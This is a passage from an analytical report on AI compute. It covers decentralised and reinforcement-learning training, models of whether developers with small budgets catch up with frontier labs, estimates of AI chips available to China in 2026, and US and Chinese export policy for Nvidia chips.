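a few times what Google used. Quality is less certain. The careful comparisons with data-parallel training stop at around 10 billion parameters and 16 sites, and Google already saw slightly lower scores with 16. The improvement with model size is encouraging, but it has to hold for models almost a hundred times larger.

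### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites because most of the computing goes into generating attempts at problems. A program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. A site that only generates attempts downloads the current model and sends back text, so it never has to average its parameters with those of other sites. A 10,000-token attempt takes up tens of kilobytes, compared with 40 GB for one full update of a 10-billion-parameter model.

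The generating sites also need less memory, since they store no gradients or optimiser state. They can work with a model that is two to five updates old, so they keep generating text while the next version downloads. They still have to receive new parameters regularly, and a model with 32 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 64 GB.

Prime Intellect used this arrangement for INTELLECT-2, which further trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 machines took part, and those generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. The ratio was this high partly because Prime Intellect discarded groups of attempts that gave no training signal, for instance because all had the same score. INTELLECT-2 is the largest decentralised run of its kind that Epoch AI found. Prime Intellect went back to a centralised cluster for its larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

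## The MIT models of whether small computing budgets catch up

Fast networks and methods like DiLoCo help a developer use more of its chips, while better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Better training methods help developers with few chips, but those with the most chips can use the same methods to build stronger models. In two papers, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) examines which effect is larger in the long run by calculating how a growing gap in training compute affects the gap in model capability.

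### How fast training methods improve

For some time, most forecasters relied on a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues. According to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Ho's team compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance had halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). This is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, which people often round to threefold.

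Later studies used other methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one index and tracks how much compute a given score takes. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, an institute concerned with the risks of AI, uses only models that reached some level of capability with less compute than any earlier model. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models of old and new designs and extrapolated the differences to larger ones. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han published *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which reports an experiment that combined model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho reviewed much of the evidence and gave a new best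 guess.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in the compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, for large models | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | Pretraining, 2019–2025, for very small models | 1.57× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining | 6×, or 10× to 20× by other methods |
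| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level | 16× (median) to 60× (weighted average) |
| Ho's best guess (2026) | All training | 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) |

One reason for the disagreement is that developers rarely publish their training compute, so the result can depend on a few models. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. At that pace, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. Statistical models avoid such absurd results but need strong assumptions. The 2024 estimate assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any one time, and the economist Parker Whitfill argued that the true rate might be up to nine times slower.

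The estimates also differ in how they treat data. Patel and Han found that, over six years, better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better model designs by 3.7. Their yearly figure for both together implies a total of about 15, so the two gains partly overlap. Distillation can save even more. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute, but the 3% excludes the compute needed to train the larger model first. High estimates like MIRI's are therefore better evidence of how little compute a follower needs to reach a known level than of how fast the best models improve.

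Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues traced most of the past gains to two changes that help more as compute grows. The larger gain came from switching from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, which nearly all language models now use. The other came from a better balance between model size and training text. At the largest scale they considered, about 10²² FLOP, all improvements together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the improvements may have cut it by a factor of only 20 in about a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from cheaper hardware. If this is right, large developers have benefited far more from new methods than small ones. But the experiments with LSTMs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result depends on extending a trend by five orders of magnitude.

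The disagreement makes only a modest difference when the compute gap is moderate. If one side again has 7.2 times the compute of the other and both increase their training compute fivefold a year, the side with less compute is about 11 months behind if methods improve by a factor of 1.57 a year, and about six months behind if they improve tenfold a year.

### Wider access and better models

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe the access effect and the performance effect, which Heim and Huang later applied to DeepSeek. The distinction builds on a 2020 paper by Tucker and colleagues about models that need less training data. Hardware prices determine how many operations a given sum buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations produce. When hardware gets cheaper or algorithms improve, a given level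 of performance costs less (the access effect) and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). In 2017, for example, it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that classified a standard set of images with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Almost anyone could then afford such a program, but a developer with $1,000 could train a better one.

If everyone's spending stays constant, the largest developer reaches each new capability first, a mid-sized company later and an individual last. By the time the individual reaches it, the largest developer has more advanced capabilities, so diffusion alone doesn't remove the leader's advantage.

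A ceiling on useful performance can let developers with small computing budgets catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the best-funded developer has almost nothing left to gain. But in a contest, a small advantage may be enough to win, as when a slightly faster trading program gets to a profitable deal first. Pilz and colleagues also note that leaders can extend their advantage by spending more and keeping new methods secret. Their curves are only conceptual, so they do not show how large the advantage becomes or how long it lasts.

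### When the frontier's advantage peaks

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, put numbers on the problem. They compare a frontier developer, whose spending grows every year, with a "meek" one that always spends the same amount, such as $1,000. Their measure is loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token of text. They take the relation between loss and training compute from experiments on language models:

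L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is compute in FLOP. The 1.7 is error that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The paper assumes that $1,000 buys 10²⁰ FLOP, which gives a loss of 2.55, or 0.85 above the floor. Halving that 0.85 takes almost 90 times as much compute.

Three yearly growth factors complete the model:

- **Hardware:** a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations.
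- **Algorithms:** each operation becomes worth 2.8 times as much, based on the 2024 estimate.
- **Frontier investment:** the leading developer spends 3.57 times as much. This is the fivefold growth in frontier training compute divided by the hardware factor.

The small developer benefits from the first two, so its effective compute grows by 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 a year. The frontier developer's grows by 3.92 × 3.57 ≈ 14.0. If both start with $1,000, the difference in their losses after t years is

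0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14.0^(−0.155t)).

The difference starts at zero. It grows at first because the frontier model improves faster, but that model soon gets close to the floor and its improvements become small. The advantage peaks when both losses are falling at the same speed. With a = 0.155 × ln 3.92 ≈ 0.212 and b = 0.155 × ln 14.0 ≈ 0.409, this happens when

a × e^(−at) = b × e^(−bt),

t = ln(b ÷ a) ÷ (b − a) = ln 1.93 ÷ 0.197 ≈ 3.3 years.

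After that the frontier's advantage shrinks, even though its lead in compute keeps growing:

| Years since budgets were equal | Frontier's compute ÷ small developer's | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | about 70 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 |

The 3.3 years begin when the starting budget was enough for a frontier model, and their length is the same for any starting budget. For $1,000, they began in 2017. GPT-2 cost between $25,000 and $50,000 in 2019, so the advantage over a budget of that size would have peaked around 2022.

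The timing depends heavily on the exponent. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had found a value of 0.057 instead of 0.155. The formula then gives 9.1 years (the paper says about 10). The height of the peak does not change in relative terms. With either exponent, the difference reaches 24% of the small model's initial distance from the floor. Faster algorithmic progress brings the peak forward, as these values from the same formula show:

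| Yearly gain from algorithms | Peak with exponent 0.155 | Peak with exponent 0.057 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 4.9 years | 13.3 years |
| 2.8× | 3.3 years | 9.1 years |
| 10× | 2.0 years | 5.4 years |

The investment factor still looks reasonable as a measure of spending. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, although these figures cover much more than training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses fivefold growth for the training compute of the largest models, but judging by the recent Claude models, this growth seems to have slowed.

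### Evidence from benchmarks

A small difference in loss might still be a large difference in ability. To check this, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson estimated how loss relates to scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU. The relationship is S-shaped, so the frontier's advantage in test scores also rises and then falls. The advantage lasts longer if a task requires several correct answers in a row. But none of the models in their data scored above 80%, so their curve levels off there, and its predictions of the advantage's size are unreliable.

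The paper also calculates how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. The number of tokens is about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss, which gives 13 when the difference peaks and about 220 after 20 years. The paper presents this increase as support for convergence, but 220 tokens is only a paragraph or two. By this measure, the models would still be fairly easy to tell apart after the frontier developer had used 110 billion times as much compute.

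The paper's data on real models are mixed. In one comparison, the best models priced for users at between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens came much closer to the best models at any price on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. This agrees with *The Price of Progress* (2025), which finds that the price of a given test result has fallen by a factor of five to ten a year, with about a factor of three coming from algorithms. But a low price for using a model does not show that anyone could have trained it on a small budget, because a developer can make a cheap model by distilling an expensive one.

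The evidence on training is weaker. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson had no figures for training compute, so they used the number of parameters, which is a poor proxy for compute when models are trained on unusually large amounts of text. On this measure, the frontier's advantage seemed constant or growing, and they call the data "inconclusive". They estimate that models with 7 billion parameters were at the frontier around 2023, so they would expect the advantage over such models to peak around 2027. A growing advantage in 2025 would fit that prediction, but the advantage they observed was largest in 2023 and 2024.

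They are also unsure whether their model applies to newer training methods such as reinforcement learning and artificial training data, which have produced much of the recent progress. Its formula describes how well an AI model learns to predict a fixed body of human text. The newer methods can teach skills that are rare or absent in that text, and performance on those skills may be far from any limit.

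### Scores with and without a ceiling

In July 2026 the same three researchers and two colleagues published *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which limits the earlier conclusion by proving that convergence depends on the measure of capability. They call a measure "meek" if the difference between two developers eventually shrinks to zero even though their compute grows at different exponential rates, and "mighty" otherwise.

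Any score with a ceiling is meek, provided it never falls as compute increases. Both developers' scores rise towards the same limit, so the difference between them disappears. This applies to every test marked from 0 to 100%, and to loss, which has a floor instead of a ceiling.

A score without a ceiling converges only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (The proof assumes that the score grows in a reasonably regular way.) The reason for this boundary is that the logarithm of exponentially growing compute rises in a straight line:

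log(bᵗ × C₀) = t × log b + log C₀.

For two developers with growth factors b and a, the ratio of their log C values approaches log b ÷ log a. Taking the logarithm again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference, which is ln(ln 14.0 ÷ ln 3.92) ≈ 0.66 with the growth factors from the earlier paper. The gap between the developers' scores is therefore permanent if scores grow like log log C, and it widens if they grow faster.

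Hardly any useful score without a ceiling grows slowly enough with compute (C) for small budgets to converge with the frontier. When compute rises from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP, log log C increases by only 0.69. The capability index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* grows roughly in proportion to log C, and on such a scale the frontier's lead grows by the same amount every year, without limit.

The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about whether small developers are catching up. Suppose a small developer's model makes an error in 1% of the steps of a task and a frontier model in 0.1%, and any error ruins the task. The small developer's model completes a ten-step task 90% of the time and the frontier model 99%. The longest task that the small developer's model can complete half the time has about 69 steps, compared with 693 for the frontier model. If both then make a tenth as many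 errors, the gap on the ten-step task shrinks from 9 percentage points to 1, while the gap in task length grows from about 620 steps to 6,200.

Fogelson and colleagues apply this to data from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI can complete, in terms of the time it takes a skilled person. They assume that the longest task a frontier model completes half the time doubles every seven months, and that a developer with a constant budget starts level with GPT-4 in March 2023. With slightly updated growth factors, the small developer progresses at 55% of the frontier's speed. Their formulas give these values:

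| | Late 2026 | Spring 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| **Task length at 50% success** | | |
| Frontier | 8 hours | 404 hours |
| Constant budget | 1.1 hours | 9.5 hours |
| **Success on a one-hour task** | | |
| Frontier | 86% | 99% |
| Constant budget | 52% | 87% |

On one-hour tasks the gap falls from 34 to 12 percentage points, while the gap in task length grows from about 7 hours to almost 400. Fogelson and colleagues describe these as stylised estimates rather than forecasts. The frontier has moved faster than they assume. Tadepalli cites METR's finding that task length has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

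The right measure depends on the use. A programmer who checks an AI agent's code every few hours mainly wants each short piece to be correct, and will eventually notice little difference between the models. A programmer who wants to hand over projects lasting several months will keep noticing a difference. In chess, a program on a cheap phone can now beat any human player, so extra compute no longer matters for beating humans, though it may still matter for beating other programs.

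### Secret methods and growing budgets

Both papers assume that every developer gets the same algorithmic progress, but leading laboratories now keep most of their methods secret. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in detail in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4. Fogelson and colleagues reply that bounded scores still converge in the long run as long as some progress reaches everyone. This is mathematically correct, but the delay can be long. If the frontier developer's methods improve by a factor of 2.8 a year and the small developer's by only 1.5, the difference in loss peaks after 4.3 years instead of 3.3, and the peak is almost twice as high.

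Methods that work best at large scale have a similar effect, since the small developer gains less from them even after publication. Distillation and downloadable models have the opposite effect because they let a follower benefit from the leader's compute as well as its ideas, though mostly for capabilities the leader already has.

The assumption of a constant budget fits an individual or a university department better than a country. China's stock of AI chips is growing, even if export controls slow the growth. Suppose that its largest training runs grow 2.5-fold a year and those in the United States fivefold, and that methods improve by a factor of 2.8 for both. These rates are only an illustration. Effective compute then grows sevenfold a year on one side and 14-fold on the other. If the United States starts with 7.2 times as much compute, China is about a year behind. A year later the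 compute ratio is 14.4 and the delay is 1.4 years. It keeps growing by about four months every year. This result does not depend on whether a score has a ceiling, because it only compares the dates at which the two sides reach the same effective compute. (The measured lag of Chinese models is shorter, which suggests that they benefit from more than their own compute and published methods.)

The gap in loss, by contrast, is almost exactly at its peak when the compute ratio is 7.2, given the exponent of 0.155, and it shrinks from then on. China could therefore be catching up in scores on ordinary tests while falling further behind in months of delay. If compute grew at the same rate on both sides, the delay would stay constant and the gap in loss would shrink.

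The effect of export controls therefore depends on which capability a government is worried about. Some harms require only that a model reach a certain level, such as being able to help a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that if the restricted country's effective compute keeps growing, the controls can delay such a capability but not prevent it permanently. The controls can preserve a lasting advantage where more capability is always useful, as in long research projects or in contests between attackers and defenders of computer networks.

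Two countries with equally good models could still differ greatly in what they do with them, because the number of copies a country can run grows with its supply of chips, without limit. Fogelson and colleagues leave to future work the question of how much economic advantage a developer gains by using extra inference compute to complete more tasks.

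## Two counts of the AI chips available to China in 2026

A country with more total compute can run more copies of a model and do larger training runs. China's total is hard to establish because Chinese companies get part of their compute from smuggled chips and data centres abroad. In spring 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published two estimates. Aqib Zakaria added up the chips that Chinese companies had acquired or could use remotely. Nick Corvino calculated how many chips it would take to do the work that Chinese AI systems do. They compared results only after both had finished, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e).

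### Counting the chips

Zakaria's total has four parts:

| Source of compute | H100e | 90% range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Company figures |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Simulation |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company figures |
| Chips used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Simulation |
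| **Total** | **2,842,000** | **1.8–4.8 million** | |

Legal purchases are the best documented because Nvidia and AMD are listed companies that report their sales. The largest item is almost 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e because the unit ignores memory. Measured by memory bandwidth, they equal about 1.8 million H100s, so the H100e total understates how much inference China can do.

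Huawei accounts for 78% of the total for Chinese chips, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Alibaba's chip company T-Head is second, with 470,000 much weaker chips that add up to 70,500 H100e. Zakaria's range allows for uncertainty in shipments and conversion factors, but not for immature software that keeps chips below their rated speed. Some of the chips were designed in China but use silicon made in Taiwan.

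For smuggled chips, Zakaria added a 2024 estimate of 140,000 from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, to a 2025 estimate of 312,000 from a Monte Carlo simulation. Such a simulation picks a random value for each unknown input from a range of likely values, repeats this many thousands of times, and shows how the results spread. The results depend heavily on the chosen ranges. After news of one large smuggling case, Zakaria raised the lower limit, which increased the 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000.

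Remote access is the largest and least certain part. Zakaria's simulation covers clusters that Chinese companies use in Southeast Asia and data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. The biggest unknown in Southeast Asia is ByteDance's cluster. The simulation then multiplies the result to allow for unreported rentals. Another analysis, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives limits of 670,000 and 9 million H100e, with the lower one more likely if press reports are accurate.

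About 48% of the total therefore comes mainly from company figures and 52% from simulations. Zakaria's overall range runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends, which is too wide unless all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, a rough calculation gives 2.2 to 4.0 million, assuming each of the four ranges is sound.

Chinese companies seem able to train large models on chips rented abroad. Zakaria doubted this because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but a reader objected that the delay is no barrier to training. The objection seems right, because the chips exchange their intermediate results inside the remote data centre, so only the training data and the finished model have to travel. According to 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, people in the data-centre business say that many Chinese AI companies train abroad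 and run their models at home. The rented chips therefore belong in a count of China's training compute, at least until the US rule of November 2026 ends access to them.

### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher figure for smuggling, 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates of the same quantity.

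One estimate starts with public allegations about diverted or missing chips, which add up to almost 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI lowers this figure to account for false or exaggerated claims and raises it for undetected cases, assuming that about a quarter of the smuggling becomes public. The median is 530,000 (180,000 to 1.6 million). The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. Its median is 700,000 (230,000 to 2.3 million).

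The detection rate matters most for the estimate based on allegations. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, so the same list of cases could imply totals that differ by a factor of eight.

Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips (466,000 against 378,000) but almost 50% higher in H100e, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were recent, faster models. The two estimates are not independent, because Zakaria used the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI's calculation from sellers uses the method and some of the numbers from the same CNAS work. Using Epoch AI's median instead of Zakaria's raises the count of all chips available to China to about 3.05 million H100e.

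Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an analysis of trade statistics that found a pattern consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. Epoch AI elsewhere equates $1 billion of such chips in 2025 with about 44,000 H100e, so this would be roughly 130,000 H100e. The analysis covers only part of the trade, so it is compatible with any of the estimates.

### Counting the work

Corvino's calculation for ChinaTalk begins with inference. Chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendation systems and surveillance in China together need an estimated 237,000 H100e running continuously. Chips that serve users are often idle, for instance at night, so Corvino assumes 55% of them are working at any moment.

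For training, Corvino started from DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours, raised by half for possible underreporting, and estimated how many runs of various sizes Chinese organisations carry out each year. The result, including experiments, is 298 million H100e-hours. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, each chip provides 2,336 useful hours:

298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000 H100e.

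Finally, Corvino divides by 20% to include chips that are in transit, newly installed, held in reserve or waiting between training runs:

(237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e.

The 20% comes from conversations and from the range other analysts commonly suggest. Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible. At 10% the answer is 5.6 million, and at 30% it is 1.9 million. Corvino also allows the 55% to vary from 40% to 70%, which widens the range to 1.6–7.2 million.

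The 237,000 is itself uncertain. Its largest single item is 50,000 H100e for businesses that use AI models through their own software. Corvino started from OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organisations used more than 1 trillion tokens a year each, and about 9,000 more than 10 billion. Taking these as exact amounts gives 290 trillion tokens. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, the work would need

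290 trillion ÷ 0.8 million ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 41,000 H100e.

Corvino then added rough figures for other American companies and assumed that Chinese businesses use 40% as much as American ones. The assumed speed of 0.8 million tokens per hour for each H100e is low, about an eighth of what DeepSeek reported for its H800s. But Corvino allots only 1,000 H100e to 300 million casual users generating 1,000 tokens a day each, who would need almost 16,000 at that speed. Smaller models could explain part of the difference, but the example shows how much the result depends on the assumed speed. Another 75,000 H100e go to recommendation systems, surveillance, military uses and industry, for which there is little public evidence.

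### How much the agreement proves

The agreement between the two counts adds little support for either, even though Corvino and Zakaria worked separately and neither adjusted a number to fit the other's. Corvino's range for fleet use alone is consistent with any supply estimate from 1.9 to 5.6 million, which covers most of Zakaria's range. ChinaTalk claims only that its figure is right to within an order of magnitude.

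The final division also counts some idle chips twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips ever bought that are doing anything at a given moment, but the number divided by it, about 558,000, already includes chips that are idle at night and training clusters that are idle between runs. The average number of chips working at any moment is 237,000 H100e for inference plus 298 million ÷ 8,760 ≈ 34,000 for training. Dividing their sum by 20% gives 1.4 million, half the published answer. Getting 2.8 million requires assuming that only about 10% of the fleet is working.

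The two counts match even less well when rented chips are considered. Zakaria's total includes more than a million H100e in foreign data centres, while Corvino's fleet consists of chips that China has bought. Companies seldom pay rent for chips they don't use. If just over half of the rented chips were in use, they could supply the entire 558,000 H100e, and the 1.8 million H100e inside China would be idle. Either Chinese companies rent far fewer chips than Zakaria estimates, or they use much more computing power than Corvino estimates.

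Official figures offer a more independent check. A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 PFLOPS at the end of 2025. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives an earlier official figure of 788,000 PFLOPS for June 2025, measured with 16-bit numbers. If the later figure uses the same format, it equals

1,590,000 ÷ 0.989 ≈ 1.6 million H100e,

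which is close to Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips inside China. However, the official figure doubled in six months, and the research firm IDC had forecast only 1,037,000 PFLOPS for the end of the year. The government may have changed what it counts, so this check is only rough.

### China's share of the world's AI compute

When ChinaTalk published its estimates, Epoch AI put the world total at about 20 million H100e. China's share of this depends on which chips belong in the count:

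| Chips counted, by Zakaria's figures | H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| All chips in China, including smuggled ones | 1.82 million | 9% |
| All chips in China and those used remotely | 2.84 million | 14% |

The narrowest count agrees with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the compute from leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Even the widest count is small compared with the roughly 3.3 million H100e that two leading American developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, together used at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

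The world total has grown quickly since then. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three*, reports that more than 60 very large data centres had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100e in July 2026, or 27% of the world's AI compute. This implies a world total of about 44 million H100e. The figure is approximate because some of the sites were still under construction, but Emberson's growth rate of 3.3 times a year gives about 40 million for the same month. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, equal to 70% of ChinaTalk's entire count.

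A fair comparison also requires a later figure for China's stock. *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026) reports a forecast by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that China will have access to 4.6 million H100e at the end of 2026. About 24% of this is remote access and 22% is smuggled chips. If the world's stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will reach 66 million H100e by then. If new sales instead keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate given in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You), the stock will reach about 55 million. China's share would then be 7% to 8%, compared with 14% a year earlier. The IFP and ChinaTalk may count somewhat differently, but such a large fall probably means that China's compute is growing much more slowly than the rest of the world's.

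### Idle chips in China

If Corvino's 20% figure were right and the unused chips worked well, China would have an overhang of more than 2 million H100e, enough for about 70 simultaneous three-month training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. Whether this overhang exists depends on why the chips are idle.

Most of the direct evidence of idle data centres is old, and much of it comes from one source. In March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* published an investigation that drew on contractors, project managers and an executive at a server company. AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) summarises it, including a claim from Chinese news outlets that up to 80% of the country's newly built computing resources were unused. EMARKETER's *From boom to bust* and Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust* draw on the same investigation, so they do not independently confirm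 it. The 80% claim covers new facilities in early 2025, not all of China's computing resources in 2026.

Other low usage figures concern central processors (CPUs), not AI chips. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) cites a rate of under 5% for the CPUs in privately held servers. TechRadar's *Like with EVs, China could flood its domestic market* reports that many Chinese data centres run at 20% to 30% of capacity, but the article is mainly about a government plan to resell spare CPU power.

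The reports also explain why many of the buildings stood empty. EMARKETER writes that local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators launched more than 500 AI data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, of which over 150 were operating. Many were in remote areas with cheap electricity, too far from users for quick responses. Meanwhile, demand was moving from training to inference, where response times matter more. Tom's Hardware adds that some centres were out of date before they were fully running.

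Sixth Tone, a Shanghai magazine, is more hopeful and compares the centres to "dark fibre", the unused optical cable that telephone companies laid before there was enough traffic to fill it. Operators could refit the centres for new services, and one in Zhengzhou was reportedly giving local technology firms vouchers for free computing. The comparison is only partly convincing, because fibre remains useful for decades while an AI chip falls far behind newer models within a few years.

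Delays in installation explain some of the idleness. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that it can take weeks or months to get delivered chips running. In a fleet that grows 3.3-fold a year, a delay of three months leaves

1 − 3.3^(−0.25) ≈ 26%

of the chips waiting at any time. For 80% to be waiting, the average delay would have to be about 16 months. China's fleet has probably grown more slowly than that, which makes the share in the pipeline smaller.

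Unused chips may also be unsuitable for frontier training. Corvino expects Chinese laboratories to train on H800s and smuggled chips, which come to about 570,000 H100e in Zakaria's count. Laboratories want these chips most, so few are likely to be idle, although Zakaria notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled ones. The unused chips are more likely to be older Nvidia models and weaker Chinese ones. Around the time of the two estimates, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, suggested on a podcast that China could simply use four or ten times as many chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replied that a single total is an incomplete measure.

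The hardware is scattered as well. Only three of the 60 largest AI data centres are in China, according to Liang. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in the country, has about 7% of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even with methods such as DiLoCo, scattered chips of different kinds are easier to use for inference than for a single large training run.

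Corvino considers a case in which inference grows fivefold during 2026. That would require about 2.3 million H100e in service, less than the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk counted before the growth began. If the idle chips were usable, Chinese companies could therefore have met the new demand almost without buying more. Yet *A big lesson of my China visit*, an Understanding AI article based on a tour of leading Chinese AI companies in spring 2026, reports as its main finding that a shortage of compute was holding them back. Idle chips elsewhere in the country had evidently not solved their problem, either because the chips were unsuitable or because there were far fewer of them than the 20% figure implies.

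## Forecasts of China's 2026 chip supply under different export rules

China's future chip supply depends on decisions in Washington and Beijing, so the number of chips it already has is a poor guide to how many it will get next year. Three forecasts published between April 2025 and early 2026 estimated China's 2026 supply in terms of total compute, not the quality of single chips or the capability of models. Each relied on an assumption about export policy that later proved at least partly wrong.

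### Decisions in Washington and Beijing

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world, partly to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before its main limits took effect.

In April 2025 the new administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, the chip it had designed for China under the 2023 limits, which amounted to a ban. In July the government reversed itself and promised licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales.

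On August 11 Trump said he might also allow a weakened version of Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the B300. The likely candidate was the B30A. According to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), it would have one processor die and four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), half as many of each as the B300. It would therefore run at about half the B300's speed, but more than 12 times as fast as the H20.

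In autumn 2025 Chinese regulators barred companies from buying the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, two Nvidia chips with reduced performance, apparently to help Chinese chipmakers.

In December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 instead of a Blackwell chip. The H200 has more memory (141 GB) than an H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so it counts as one H100e, or about 0.26 B300-equivalents (B300e). On January 13, 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications case by case. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) lists some of the conditions, including independent testing of the chips, safeguards against remote use by banned parties, and assurances that sales would not hurt US supply. The rule also capped shipments to China at half the amount of the same product sold in the United States. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they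 had to pass through the United States before going to China, and the US government collected a 25% tariff on them.

By May 2026 the department had approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

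Companies with a US licence also need China's permission to import the chips. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could get approval to buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in all, but should use Chinese chips for inference. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report, adds that each company had US clearance for up to 100,000 H200s but that Beijing wanted the chips kept outside the mainland. Companies could send them to Hong Kong, which has a separate customs system.

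### AI 2027: a 12% share of a growing total

*AI 2027* is a scenario of rapid AI progress that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in early April 2025. One of them, Romeo Dean, wrote the compute forecast that goes with it. Dean put the world's stock at 10 million H100e in March 2025 and expected 100 million by December 2027. Behind this was an assumption that factories would produce 1.65 times as many chips each year and that each chip would be 1.35 times as good:

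1.65 × 1.35 ≈ 2.2 times as much compute a year.

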